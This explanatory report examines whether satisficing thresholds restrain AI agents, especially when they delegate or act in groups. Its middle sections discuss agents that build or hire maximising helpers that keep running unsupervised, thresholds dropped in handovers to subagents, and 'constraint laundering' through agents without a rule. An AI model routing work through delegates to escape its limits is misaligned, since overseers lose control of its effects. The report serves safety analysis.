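# Whether satisficing thresholds limit optimisation pressure when many agents interact

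## Satisficing, maximising and optimisation pressure

Satisficing means taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon proposed it in the 1950s as a description of how people decide. AI safety researchers later took it up because an AI system with an imperfect objective may do less damage if it stops at an adequate result than if it pushes for the highest-scoring result it can get.

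That argument concerns one agent acting alone. Suppose a retailer runs a hundred AI purchasing agents, each instructed to find a deal that cuts the cost of the retailer's goods by 5 per cent and then stop. None of them will search the whole world market for the lowest price. But the agents may hire helpers, buy from the same few suppliers and watch one another's results, and the retailer may keep the agents with the best record and drop the others. The hundred together may therefore not be as moderate as each one alone. To find out, we need to know exactly how a threshold affects a single agent, which is difficult because people use "satisficer" for several designs that behave quite differently.

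### Simon's account

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued against the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows the available options, can rank every outcome and picks the highest. He saw no evidence that people carry out these computations when making complex choices. In the simplest version of his alternative model, outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the boundary between the two is the aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology. A person selling a house might count any price over $15,000 as satisfactory, even though they would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One reason Simon gave for modelling the choice this way is that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

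Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of the research since then, reduce the model to a short procedure. An agent sets an aspiration level, searches until it finds an option that meets that level, and takes that option. If it finds none within a fixed period, it adjusts the level and searches again. Simon introduced the word "satisficing" a year after the model, in a 1956 paper in which he showed that an organism with very limited cognitive abilities could survive by following such a rule.

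Simon used the threshold to save work, not to restrain anyone. In the middle of a chess game, sixteen further moves, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. Simon tried the method on two positions and had to examine fewer than a hundred lines of play in each, because a player who wants a "good" move rather than the "best" one can stop on finding it. A threshold set to save effort may well change once searching gets easier, which is a drawback in a safety measure for machines whose computing keeps getting cheaper.

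An agent can also use a threshold and still be a maximiser. Simon's appendix works out the house seller's best acceptance price for each day, which equals the amount the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and choosing well afterwards. Suppose one offer comes each day, equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and the seller must take whatever comes on the last day. The last day's offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the day before, the seller should accept anything above $15,000. With two days left, the seller can therefore expect $16,250, which becomes the acceptance price one day earlier. This seller is maximising the expected sale price and would raise the threshold at once if waiting became more profitable, even though the behaviour looks like satisficing from outside.

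The philosopher Chris Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, makes a corresponding distinction about human choice. Some agents aim at the best and settle for less because of a countervailing consideration. Others reject the better option because the good-enough one gets them what they really want. Tucker applies the word "satisficing" only to the second kind, and finds that defenders of satisficing tend to argue only for the first. The two are also easy to confuse in AI agents, where an agent that stops because search takes too many resources may not stop when search takes fewer.

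### Three designs under one name

U is the score an agent pursues, and E[U] is its expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by probability. A maximiser picks the action with the highest E[U]. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write this as arg max, which takes a function from actions to rewards and returns the action with the highest reward. Unless several actions tie for the highest, the agent has no discretion.

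With a threshold t, at least three rules are possible:

- **Threshold rule:** accept any policy with E[U] ≥ t.
- **Capped rule:** maximise E[min(U, t)], so that score above t counts for nothing.
- **Search rule:** go through the options in some order and stop at the first acceptable one.

In this report, "satisficer" on its own means an agent with the threshold rule. An agent with the capped rule is a "capped maximiser", and one with the search rule is a "sequential satisficer".

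The threshold rule is the one in Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a short post that much of the later AI safety discussion goes back to. Its example is an agent that scores one point per paperclip and has a target expected score of 9. The agent is satisfied once it is 90 per cent sure it has built ten paperclips. A commenter on the post pointed out that a 10<sup>-100</sup> chance of 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips would also satisfy it, since the expected number is ten, and that a capped maximiser would refuse that gamble. The table compares the gamble with three other plans, using the same target.

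| Plan | E[U] | E[min(U, 9)] |
|---|---|---|
| Modest: 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| Shaky: 12 paperclips with probability 0.9, otherwise none | 10.8 | 8.1 |
| Drastic: a million paperclips for certain | 1,000,000 | 9 |
| Long shot: 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips with probability 10<sup>-100</sup> | 10 | about 10<sup>-99</sup> |

A maximiser takes the drastic plan. The satisficer accepts all four plans, and its definition doesn't specify which one it takes. It may take the modest plan or the same drastic plan as the maximiser.

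The capped maximiser rejects the shaky plan and the long shot, and is indifferent between the modest plan and the drastic one if both are certain to deliver at least nine paperclips. If the modest plan delivers its nine with probability 99.9 per cent and the drastic plan delivers at least nine with probability 99.999 per cent, the capped scores are 8.991 and 8.99991, and the agent chooses the drastic plan. Paperclips beyond the ninth no longer raise its score, but any increase in the probability of reaching nine still does. Armstrong's post also notes in passing that an agent with a bounded score may obsessively count the paperclips it already has.

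A similar rule to the capped one gives a score of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it, so the agent maximises its probability of success. Simon's two-valued pay-off has this form, and Artinger and colleagues trace it through economics to a 1968 model of a decision maker who minimises the chance of bankruptcy. The step need not be sharp. In *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, Li, Wang and Zhou (2025) gave a machine-checked proof that a score function which stays within a tolerance ε of such a step has only one possible cutoff as long as ε is below one half. An agent with a softened step is still a maximiser.

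The sequential satisficer's choice depends on the order of search. It takes the modest plan and never looks at the drastic one if ordinary plans come up first, but it takes a drastic plan if a clever planner lists those first. Simon knew that the order mattered and admitted that he had no theory of it for chess; for the house seller, the market determines the order. Simon's test of acceptability was also stricter than a threshold on expected value, because every possible outcome of an action had to be satisfactory. That would exclude the shaky plan and the long shot from the start.

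The height of the threshold matters under all of these rules. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study agents that choose repeatedly among options with unknown pay-offs. If the best option pays off 70 per cent of the time and the next best 60 per cent, a threshold of 65 per cent leaves only one acceptable option, so satisficing becomes optimising. If no option can meet the threshold, their agent keeps exploring indefinitely. A threshold can moderate an agent only if many options meet it.

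### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The retailer's agents try to save money, but the retailer also wants sound goods that arrive on time, from suppliers who will still be in business next year. The saving is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for this wider aim. In ordinary deals, saving money serves that aim, because a buyer who compares quotes carefully pays less for the same goods. Suppose that comparing quotes can save up to 6 per cent. To save 10 per cent, an agent has to choose suppliers who use thinner material, and to save 20 per cent, suppliers who skip their safety tests. A maximiser saves the 20 per cent and leaves the retailer worse off than if it had saved nothing.

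This pattern is known as Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often it happens in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems. They gave an agent proxy rewards at varying distances from the true reward, made it optimise each proxy harder in steps, and recorded the true reward at each step. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell. A wrong proxy therefore often does no such harm, at least in worlds of this kind. The percentage depends on how the researchers sampled their worlds and rewards, so it is not a failure rate for deployed systems. One remedy they propose is to stop optimising early, and they prove that their stopping rule avoids the fall.

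A threshold is a cruder version of the same remedy. An agent that stops at 5 per cent can stop while comparing quotes is still enough to reach that figure. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) classifies an agent's objective as catastrophic by what happens to human value in the limit of unbounded optimisation, which an agent that halts at an adequate score never reaches. The abstract of Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers, in *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a maximiser that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer limits optimisation differently from a threshold, by instead drawing at random from the top fraction of a reference set of actions.

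### Measuring the pressure in bits

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) quantifies how hard an agent optimises as log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that a random selection would produce an outcome at least as good as the one the agent reached. Each additional bit halves p. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so p is one quarter and the optimisation power is 2 bits. Choosing the best of 1,000 outcomes is about 10 bits, and choosing the best of a million is about 20.

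A score in bits means little without the distribution that defines "random". For the purchasing agents, a sensible base distribution is the spread of deals that human buyers ordinarily make. If the base distribution were random strings of text typed into a contract, any reasonable deal would score hundreds of bits.

A plain satisficer's threshold sets a minimum for optimisation pressure but no maximum. Suppose that one ordinary deal in 1,000 saves 5 per cent or more. An agent with a 5 per cent threshold then applies at least about 10 bits of pressure, because its rule excludes every deal below the threshold. It can apply much more, because the rule permits every other deal, including a one-in-a-million deal with a supplier that skips safety tests.

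The sequential satisficer has a limit on how much more likely it can make any deal, provided that it draws deals at random from the base distribution and takes the first that meets its threshold. Each acceptable deal then becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was among human buyers, and no deal's probability rises by a larger factor. Dangers that are rare enough among ordinary deals therefore stay fairly rare. If one ordinary deal in ten million is disastrous, the agent strikes a disastrous deal at most once in 10,000 times. It looks at about 1,000 deals on average before it stops. This is probably the best case for thresholds in a single agent, but it depends as much on the random order of search as on the threshold. An agent with the same threshold that looks at the most promising deals first loses the guarantee.

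### From one agent to a hundred

Suppose each of the hundred purchasing agents searches at random among ordinary deals, stops at the first that saves 5 per cent, and applies no more than about 10 bits of optimisation pressure. This is a per-agent bound. A system-level bound would limit the pressure that the hundred agents, together with whatever process builds, selects and connects them, exert on the world. People who recommend satisficing as a safety measure need a system-level bound, but a threshold, if it works, provides only a per-agent one.

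If the retailer collects the hundred deals and signs only the one with the largest saving, that deal is typically about the best in 100,000, which is nearly 17 bits. Every agent stayed within its limit, and the extra bits came from the retailer's choice.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) divides up optimisation in machine learning in a similar way. In its model, the training process applies P bits of optimisation, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and the trained algorithm may itself apply x bits to each new task. Finding such an algorithm uses f(x) of the training process's bits, and the remaining P − f(x) go into tuning its behaviour directly. A threshold inside the trained agent can at most limit x, and does not reduce P.

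The per-agent bound is enough when the harm from each deal depends on that deal alone. If each agent multiplies the expected harm of an ordinary deal by at most 1,000, then the hundred agents together cause at most 1,000 times the expected harm of a hundred ordinary deals, because expected harms add up whether or not the agents act independently. This reasoning fails when the harm depends on how the deals combine, as when a hundred moderate orders reach one small supplier in the same week. It also does not cover agents that change, either because they delegate the search to something stronger or because their thresholds move.

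## Satisficers that build or hire maximisers

A purchasing agent with a 5 per cent threshold can meet it by searching for a deal itself, or by building or hiring another agent, a delegate, to search on its behalf. The purchasing agent's threshold does not limit how hard the delegate searches. Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that if an agent can alter its own program, the easiest way to meet its threshold may be to turn itself into a maximiser.

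### Armstrong's argument

The argument starts from an inequality about the same score U:

E[U, given an agent that maximises U] ≥ E[U, given an agent that satisfices U]

The satisficer differs from the maximiser only in that it sometimes passes over the decision with the highest expected U. If the satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning into a maximiser, which could follow that strategy or a better one. If the strategy is complicated and the rewriting is simple, the satisficer will find it easier to rewrite itself. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless very good programming rules out every variant of this self-rewriting.

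The inequality holds almost by definition, but only for expected U. One commenter objected that a satisficer might be more cautious than a maximiser and turn down lottery tickets that a maximiser would buy. Armstrong agreed and replied that this caution is why the satisficer is worse at raising expected U. That reply holds for an agent using the threshold rule, but not for a capped maximiser, which will refuse to become a maximiser of U if it foresees that it would then take gambles like the long shot described earlier.

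Armstrong mentions one exception in passing: other agents may penalise an agent for being a maximiser. This hardly matters for a single agent in a laboratory, but such penalties could be common among traders. Suppose a purchasing agent would save 8 per cent as a maximiser, but suppliers who recognise a maximiser raise their quotes by 4 per cent. The saving falls to about 4.3 per cent, below the threshold, and the agent does better to remain a satisficer. This protection depends on suppliers recognising maximisers, since one that passes for a satisficer escapes the penalty.

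The weakest step is the one about ease, because the threshold rule gives no preference to easy policies over hard ones. To show that the agent will probably become a maximiser, and not just that doing so is acceptable, we need a further assumption, such as a search that finds simple plans first or a penalty for effort. The inequality therefore doesn't justify the word "want" in the post's title. Another commenter asked whether a satisficer that already expected a high enough score wouldn't be satisfied to remain one. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser meets the requirement by itself, while staying a satisficer might not. So the agent has a motive to become a maximiser only where its present way of choosing falls short of the threshold.

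### The game show

BruceyB, a commenter on Armstrong's post, constructed such a case. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is about to play a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

Before the toss, Sally predicts that if she wins, she will take the offer of 9 because it meets her target. Her expected score is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would turn down the 9 and collect 10, for an expected score of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. That meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

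The trouble comes from applying the same threshold before and after the toss. Before the toss, Sally needs 10 if she wins, because she gets 8 if she loses and the two must average 9. Once she has won, the 8 no longer counts, so 9 is enough.

BruceyB called the example contrived, and small changes do undo it. Sally has no need to change if her target is 8.5 or less, and changing does not help if her target is above 9. How she breaks ties also matters, because the threshold rule itself accepts both the 9 and the 10. BruceyB assumes that she takes the first acceptable prize.

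| What Sally does if she wins | E[U] | E[min(U, 9)] |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the first acceptable prize | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Picks either acceptable prize at random | 8.75 | 8.5 |
| Always takes the larger acceptable prize | 9 | 8.5 |
| Has become a maximiser of U | 9 | 8.5 |

If Sally always takes the larger of two acceptable prizes, she reaches 9 without any rewriting. Under the capped rule, all four rows score the same, so she gains nothing by changing. She could also make a smaller change than becoming a maximiser, such as a binding promise to refuse the first prize.

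She could also choose her whole strategy before the toss and keep to it, which decision theorists call being updateless. "Refuse the 9" is then the only strategy that meets her target, and she follows it while remaining a satisficer. Armstrong took this to mean that an updateless satisficer already behaves like a maximiser in many situations, and that one with limited computing power might rewrite itself as a precaution, because it cannot work out every strategy in advance. A commenter replied, rightly it seems, that the agent's old tie-breaking rule still decides when several strategies clear the threshold, so an updateless satisficer has to act like a maximiser only when its threshold is close to the best score it could get.

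### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

*Reflective stability*, an article in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, describes the problem more generally. Under its definition, an agent is reflectively stable in some regard if, when it can choose how to build a successor or modify its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that regard. A paperclip maximiser is stable in its goal because any successor with another goal would make fewer paperclips. Reflective consistency is a weaker condition, which requires only that the agent would approve of a successor like itself.

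Arbital's *Other-izing* explains why a satisficer is consistent but not stable. A satisficer approves any policy that it expects to reach its threshold, θ. It therefore approves building either another satisficer or a maximiser, provided it expects that successor to reach θ. Its approval depends only on the expected result, not on how the successor achieves it.

A satisficer using the same test can approve bad successors as well as overly strong ones. Suppose θ is 0.95 and the agent knows a policy worth 0.98. It could mix in a worthless policy about 3 per cent of the time and still meet the threshold. It could likewise approve a successor that fails completely three times in a hundred.

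A satisficer can also bring in maximising without fully rewriting itself, though that is the most visible case. Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out that an agent ranks candidates at many steps in planning, and that taking the highest-ranking one is as easy as taking a random good one. Each such step can add some maximising without creating anything that looks like a new agent. Because of this, and because even a thermostat forces part of the world to a particular temperature, it is hard to write a rule against building maximisers. Alignment researchers call this the subagent problem. A limit on an agent's own choices does not automatically cover what the agent makes, and nobody has a clear test for when a tool becomes an agent. A ban on maximisers could also miss dangerous machines that are not maximisers. One commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a self-copying paperclip machine that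 is nowhere near a maximiser and would still be "insanely dangerous".

Arbital does describe a satisficer whose mildness would last. All its thinking would run locally on fixed, known algorithms that definitely don't maximise, and it would build nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. That excludes most AI agents in use today, since writing and running programs is a large part of their work. (Arbital credits quantilizers with more resistance to becoming maximisers.)

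### How likely an acceptable plan is to be a drastic one

If a satisficer is indifferent among the plans that meet its threshold, the risk depends on what most of those plans are like. Alexander Turner's work on power-seeking gives a partial answer. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use the video game Pac-Man as an illustration in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. A ghost kills the player if he goes left, but if he goes right, he survives and can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings, and a maximiser survives under four of them because two of the three endings require survival.

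Turner also derived the result for satisficers that choose uniformly at random among the outcomes above their threshold. If only a score of 10 is acceptable, the satisficer behaves like the maximiser and survives under four of the six assignments. If 5 is also acceptable, death and one fruit both qualify under four assignments, so the satisficer has an even chance of survival. Under the other two, only the fruits qualify, so it survives. Death is never more likely than survival, so lowering the threshold doesn't reverse the tendency to keep options open, which is roughly what "power" means in this work.

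Under the general theorem, if every setting of an agent's parameters that favours a small set of outcomes has n distinct rearrangements that favour a larger set, then at least n times as many settings favour the larger set. This count treats every rearrangement of the scores as equal, but designers choose scores for a purpose. The satisficer in the result also picks among outcomes and can bring about whichever it picks. An agent that draws ordinary actions at random and stops at the first good one may never come near the outcomes that take power to reach.

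Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes how much such theorems show about danger. Power may be useful for many of an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it, and an agent may pursue some power without going to catastrophic lengths. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. The objection seems sound for satisficers. Turner's result removes one reason for thinking a threshold safe, which is that an agent content with little will have no use for power, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular satisficer will build a maximiser.

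### Leaving a helper running

Designers can stop an agent from rewriting itself by denying it access to its own code, but a commenter on Armstrong's post noted that it could still build something else. An agent that builds a maximising helper keeps its own threshold, which it would lose by rewriting itself, and stops when it reaches that threshold while the helper continues. Another commenter thought the real problem with satisficers was that a simple and effective way to satisfice is often to construct a "resource-gathering minion", which may continue unsupervised after its maker is satisfied.

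Suppose a purchasing agent sets up an automated negotiator, reaches its threshold of a 5 per cent saving and ends its run. Nobody told the negotiator to stop at 5 per cent, so it keeps pressing suppliers. The purchasing agent has no reason to switch it off, because the expected saving is above the threshold either way. Something similar but harmless can already happen in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to its documentation, a background subagent can end its turn and leave a command running.

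Armstrong tried to fix this by designing an agent that must remain satisfied in future, so that it has to look after what it leaves behind, but he could not get the design to work. If the agent must never let its expected score fall below the threshold, it can blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it reaches that level, so that no new information arrives to lower its expectation.

Penalising effort looks more promising, but only if the penalty covers everyone who does the work. Suppose a purchasing agent loses one point for each hour of its own computing. A search would take it ten hours and writing instructions for a delegate would take one, so delegating saves nine points, even if the delegate then runs for a thousand hours. Arbital describes the same temptation in people, where a clever enough human may get lazy and build an AI to do the job because that takes only bounded effort.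 If the purchasing agent also loses points for the delegate's thousand hours, it does better to search for itself. Claude Code partly does this, since a subagent's requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation. A firm that hires an outside service sees only a fee, which may be small however hard the service works.

### A ceiling on expected score

In 2017 Armstrong described a "doubly bounded" satisficer that does avoid turning directly into a maximiser of U. It aims to keep E[U] inside an interval, say between 9 and 11 paperclips. A maximiser that would make a million paperclips puts E[U] far above 11, so the agent rejects it both as a future self and as a delegate. A commenter on the 2011 post had suggested a nearly identical agent, which scores 1 when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise.

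The upper bound rules out a maximiser of U only where that maximiser would overshoot. If there is only enough wire for ten paperclips, a maximiser of U makes ten and is acceptable. The bound also allows maximisers of other scores, such as a delegate that scores highest at exactly ten paperclips. This delegate keeps E[U] close to 10, but it may use every resource it can find to make sure of the count. The agent can also gamble, because the bounds apply to an average. If it starts the million-paperclip maximiser with probability 1 in 100,000 and otherwise makes nothing, E[U] is exactly 10. If a hundred such agents gamble independently, the chance that at least one maximiser starts is about 1 in 1,000.

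The doubly bounded satisficer isn't reflectively stable either, because it will approve any successor that keeps the number of paperclips inside the interval, however that successor chooses its actions. Its bounds also don't limit effects that leave the number of paperclips unchanged.

### Delegates from a market

An agent that hires a delegate has less say in its design than one that builds its own, because it must choose from what is on offer. Suppose the retailer's hundred purchasing agents can each hire any of twenty negotiating services. Twelve save less than 5 per cent on average. Six save between 5 and 6 per cent by comparing quotes. Two are maximisers, and save 20 per cent by finding suppliers who skip their safety tests. If each agent picks at random among the eight services that meet the 5 per cent threshold, maximisers negotiate about 25 of the hundred deals, although every purchasing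 agent is a satisficer. If the retailer raises the threshold to 7 per cent, only the two maximisers qualify, and they negotiate all hundred deals.

Chains of delegation make this worse. A satisficer may hire either kind of agent, but a maximiser of the saving has a reason to hire only maximisers, since a satisficing delegate might settle for less. Once a maximiser enters the chain, the agents below it will therefore tend to be maximisers too. If each satisficer has a one-in-four chance of hiring a maximiser, and maximisers hire only maximisers, the chance that the last agent is a maximiser is 1 − (3/4)<sup>k</sup> after k hirings, or 58 per cent after three and 94 per cent after ten. The last agent chooses the supplier, and the threshold at the top of the chain has little bearing on how it chooses.

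*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula for a milder problem, the loss of a user's intent as a task passes from agent to agent. If each handover loses 3 per cent, a five-agent chain loses about 14 per cent and a ten-agent chain about 26 per cent. Both calculations assume that no agent further down the chain can correct a mistake. A delegate that sees the user's original request might be able to, and some recent systems let delegates see it. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), the orchestrator, which assigns the work, must pass on the user's task description word for word.

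### What AI agents pass on to their subagents

AI agents now delegate routinely, so we can observe some of this. A typical subagent starts with very little information. Nous Research's documentation for its Hermes agent warns developers that a subagent has "zero knowledge" of the earlier conversation and gets almost all its information about the task from two fields that the parent agent fills in. In Claude Code, a subagent normally inherits the permission rules and the project's standing instructions, but not the conversation. Some built-in subagents also start without most of the standing instructions, and Anthropic advises users to restate any rule those subagents need.

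Permissions therefore reach a subagent differently from thresholds. Software passes on a rule against deleting files, but if the user mentioned in conversation that a 5 per cent saving would be enough, the subagent finds out only if the main agent includes it in the instructions.

Models are not very good at writing instructions for subagents. In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 33 commercial models 110 scenarios, each with a set of subagent roles and a shuffled list of facts. The models had to give every role exactly the facts it needed. On average they succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts, and the best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 62.0 per cent. The standard is strict, since one superfluous fact counts as failure. For thresholds, omissions matter more than superfluous facts, because a remark about what is good enough is often part of the background that roles share.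 Depending on how the roles were arranged, models left out the shared background for 12 to 39 per cent of the roles that did the work and 17 to 45 per cent of those that reviewed it. The benchmark does not test what subagents do with the instructions, and stronger models have appeared since.

Teachers and engineers have noticed that instructions to subagents can lack a stopping point. Course slides from UT Austin contrast a vague request to research a topic and "be thorough", annotated "When should it stop?", with one that asks for at most five claims and tells the subagent to stop at three sources. *AOrchestra* (2026), a system that creates subagents automatically, counts down the remaining steps in each subagent's prompt and tells the subagent to finish as soon as the task is done or only five steps are left. *Where Autonomy Belongs* allows three attempts at each task.

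Most of these are limits on effort, and agents can treat such a limit as an amount to use up. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that search for evidence with tools, including several small open models. They often kept querying a source after judging it useless. When told they had a budget of eight actions, agents facing a source that kept failing typically answered at the eighth. With a budget of sixteen, they typically answered at the sixteenth, after about twice as many calls to the failing source and with no more success.

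Larger models have a related weakness. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier agents in four environments and found that they were consistently too optimistic about their budgets and kept spending on tasks unlikely to succeed. Stopping early would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) used on failed runs. Training reduced the problem, so it may not last. For now, a delegate given a budget instead of a threshold will probably search for longer than a satisficer would.

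*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing thresholds across a handover. Its agents managed a simulated share portfolio, with instructions to minimise emissions until a specified threshold had passed and then return to maximising profit. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch, and most then kept fairly close to the profit goal, with Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main exceptions. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, run the first part and ten steps past the switch, and gave its record to newer models to continue. More of them failed to return fully to the profit goal. In the longer version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned fully within ten steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but kept the existing low-emission shares instead of selling them. Each condition had only ten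 runs and the models date from 2025, so the exact ranking means little. But the result suggests that a delegate can inherit a failure to stop from the record it is given, even when its own instructions are clear.

Limits can also disappear when one agent hands a task to another. *SARC* (2026) calls one version of this "constraint laundering", in which an agent with a firm rule against some action calls on another agent without that rule to perform it. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the example of permission to inspect files becoming permission to edit them when it is passed to a subagent. This is a position paper and does not measure how common such failures are. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) sets up an experiment that resembles the market for negotiators. A planning agent can hand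 its task to a specialist within its own organisation or to a more attractive one outside. The owner's rules forbid using the outside specialist without approval.

None of these studies tests whether an agent given a "good enough" target hires a maximiser to reach it. But they make the hiring half of Armstrong's argument more plausible than it looked in 2011, because an agent can escape its threshold without planning to, just by leaving the threshold out of a message to the agent it hires.

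### Limits that pass down the chain

The usual remedy is to have the system, not the agent, pass limits on to subagents. SARC makes each subagent inherit the firm rules of the agent that called it, and the calling agent must check any rule that the subagent cannot. *Bounded Agents* (2026) attaches a budget to the whole chain, with ceilings on six quantities, including the depth of delegation, irreversible effects and computing cost. Each ceiling can be lowered from one agent to the next but never raised. The surrounding software tracks the budget, and the agents cannot negotiate it.

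Other systems restrict how agents delegate. *SearchSwarm* (2026) lets the main agent use subagents, but the subagents cannot delegate further. *LCM* (2026) requires each level to hand over strictly less than it received, which prevents an agent from handing its entire task to a copy of itself, which could then do the same, without end. Its developers saw no runaway delegation in their tests. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of subagents and twenty running at once, with no limit on the total over a session.

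Such ceilings are easier to enforce than a threshold, because software can count steps and payments without judging how an agent decides. They may well prevent more harm for that reason. But they restrict only the delegate's means, so a negotiator that stays under all six ceilings can still choose the supplier with the largest saving and no safety tests, if that supplier is easy to find. The ceilings also bind only delegates that run on the same infrastructure, and services hired from outside usually do not. Each budget covers a single chain, so a hundred purchasing agents can start a hundred chains, each with its own full budget.

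## Small contributions that add up past a shared limit

A threshold fails when an agent delegates the search to another agent that has none, but thresholds can also fail when every agent keeps to its own. Some harms depend on the combined total of several agents' actions, such as the number of orders they send to one supplier. Each agent can stop where its designers intended while the total still passes the point where damage begins.

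### Manheim's two models

Manheim (2018) describes two small models of this failure in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Both are cases of what Manheim calls accidental steering, in which several agents, not necessarily malicious, alter a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate.

In the first model, group overoptimisation, agent i pursues a metric M<sub>i</sub>, which is a proxy for its goal G<sub>i</sub>. The two agree up to a danger point a, and beyond it the relation reverses:

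M<sub>i</sub> = G<sub>i</sub>, where M<sub>i</sub> ≤ a

M<sub>i</sub> = M<sub>i</sub>(a) − G<sub>i</sub>, where M<sub>i</sub> > a

Agent i can move the metric by an amount α<sub>i</sub>. Each α<sub>i</sub> is smaller than the danger point a, but their sum is larger. For example, if a is 10 and six agents can each add 3, none of them can reach a alone, but together they push the metric to 18. If we read M<sub>i</sub>(a) as the metric's value at the danger point, which is 10, the goal's value falls from 10 when the metric is at 10 to 10 − 18 = −8 when it is at 18.

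A threshold can prevent this if the agents see the shared metric and act in turn. If each agent is satisfied once the metric reaches 8, the first three bring it to 9 by adding 3 each, and the other three do nothing. If all six act at the same moment, each sees a metric of zero and adds 3, so the metric reaches 18 as before.

The second model, catastrophic threshold failure, takes away the view of the shared metric. Each agent sees only its own variable, x<sub>i</sub>:

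M<sub>i</sub> = x<sub>i</sub>

G<sub>i</sub> = a + Σx<sub>i</sub>, where Σx<sub>i</sub> ≤ T

G<sub>i</sub> = a − Σx<sub>i</sub>, where Σx<sub>i</sub> > T

Here a is a constant, and T is the total above which the system breaks. With a = 0, T = 100 and five agents, if each agent sets its variable to 19, the total and the value of the goal are both 95. If each raises its variable to 21, the total is 105 and the value of the goal is −105, although every agent's own score has risen. Although the agents in this model collaborate, they cannot see one another's variables, so Manheim finds no obvious way for them to keep the total below T.

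Agents don't have to be powerful optimisers to cause such failures. Manheim cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. Manheim thinks satisficing can help against accidental overoptimisation but not against systemic failures that come from agents interacting. The paper doesn't argue this at length, but we can work out the reasoning from one of its examples, overfishing.

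### A fishery with contented boats

Suppose a fish stock renews by 100 tonnes a year, and each boat stops for the year once it has caught 4 tonnes. Twenty boats take 80 tonnes, and the stock grows. Thirty boats take 120 tonnes, and the stock shrinks by 20 tonnes a year. Each boat has the same limit in both fleets, and testing any one boat on its own would not reveal the problem, since a catch of 4 tonnes does no harm by itself.

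If N agents each stop at a target t, their total is at most N × t. This bound protects the stock only if somebody controls N and keeps N × t under the limit, which here means allowing no more than 25 boats.

The bound also depends on boats stopping once they reach the threshold. Under the threshold rule, a catch of 40 tonnes is as acceptable as one of 4, so N × t is the minimum total catch that satisfies every boat, not a maximum. Thirty satisfied boats must have caught at least 120 tonnes between them, so the fleet can avoid overfishing only if some boats catch less than 4 tonnes.

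Satisficing still slows the depletion. Suppose a fish stock starts at 1,000 tonnes and renews by 100 tonnes a year. Thirty boats that each stop at 4 tonnes a year would take 120 tonnes a year and use up the stock in fifty years. Thirty maximisers that can each land 20 tonnes would take 600 tonnes a year and use it up in two. Real stocks renew more slowly as they shrink, so fifty years is an overestimate, but a slow decline gives people a chance to notice it and act.

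Controlling N is likely to be harder with AI agents than with boats, because a new copy of an agent costs far less than a new boat. The threshold limits how much each satisficing boat catches but not how many boats there are, so an owner who wants as much fish as possible can launch more of them. Lowering t doesn't help for long, because if the authorities halve the target to 2 tonnes, the owner can double the fleet.

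### When the targets cannot all be met

The thirty boats can catch 120 tonnes a year only while there is old stock to draw on. Once that is gone, they can catch at most 100 tonnes a year. An even split gives each boat 3.33 tonnes, so none reaches its 4-tonne target. Twenty-five boats could all reach the target, but with 26 an even split gives each only 3.85 tonnes, and they all miss it. If the fish go to whoever arrives first, most boats can still reach 4 tonnes, but each has a reason to get there before the others.

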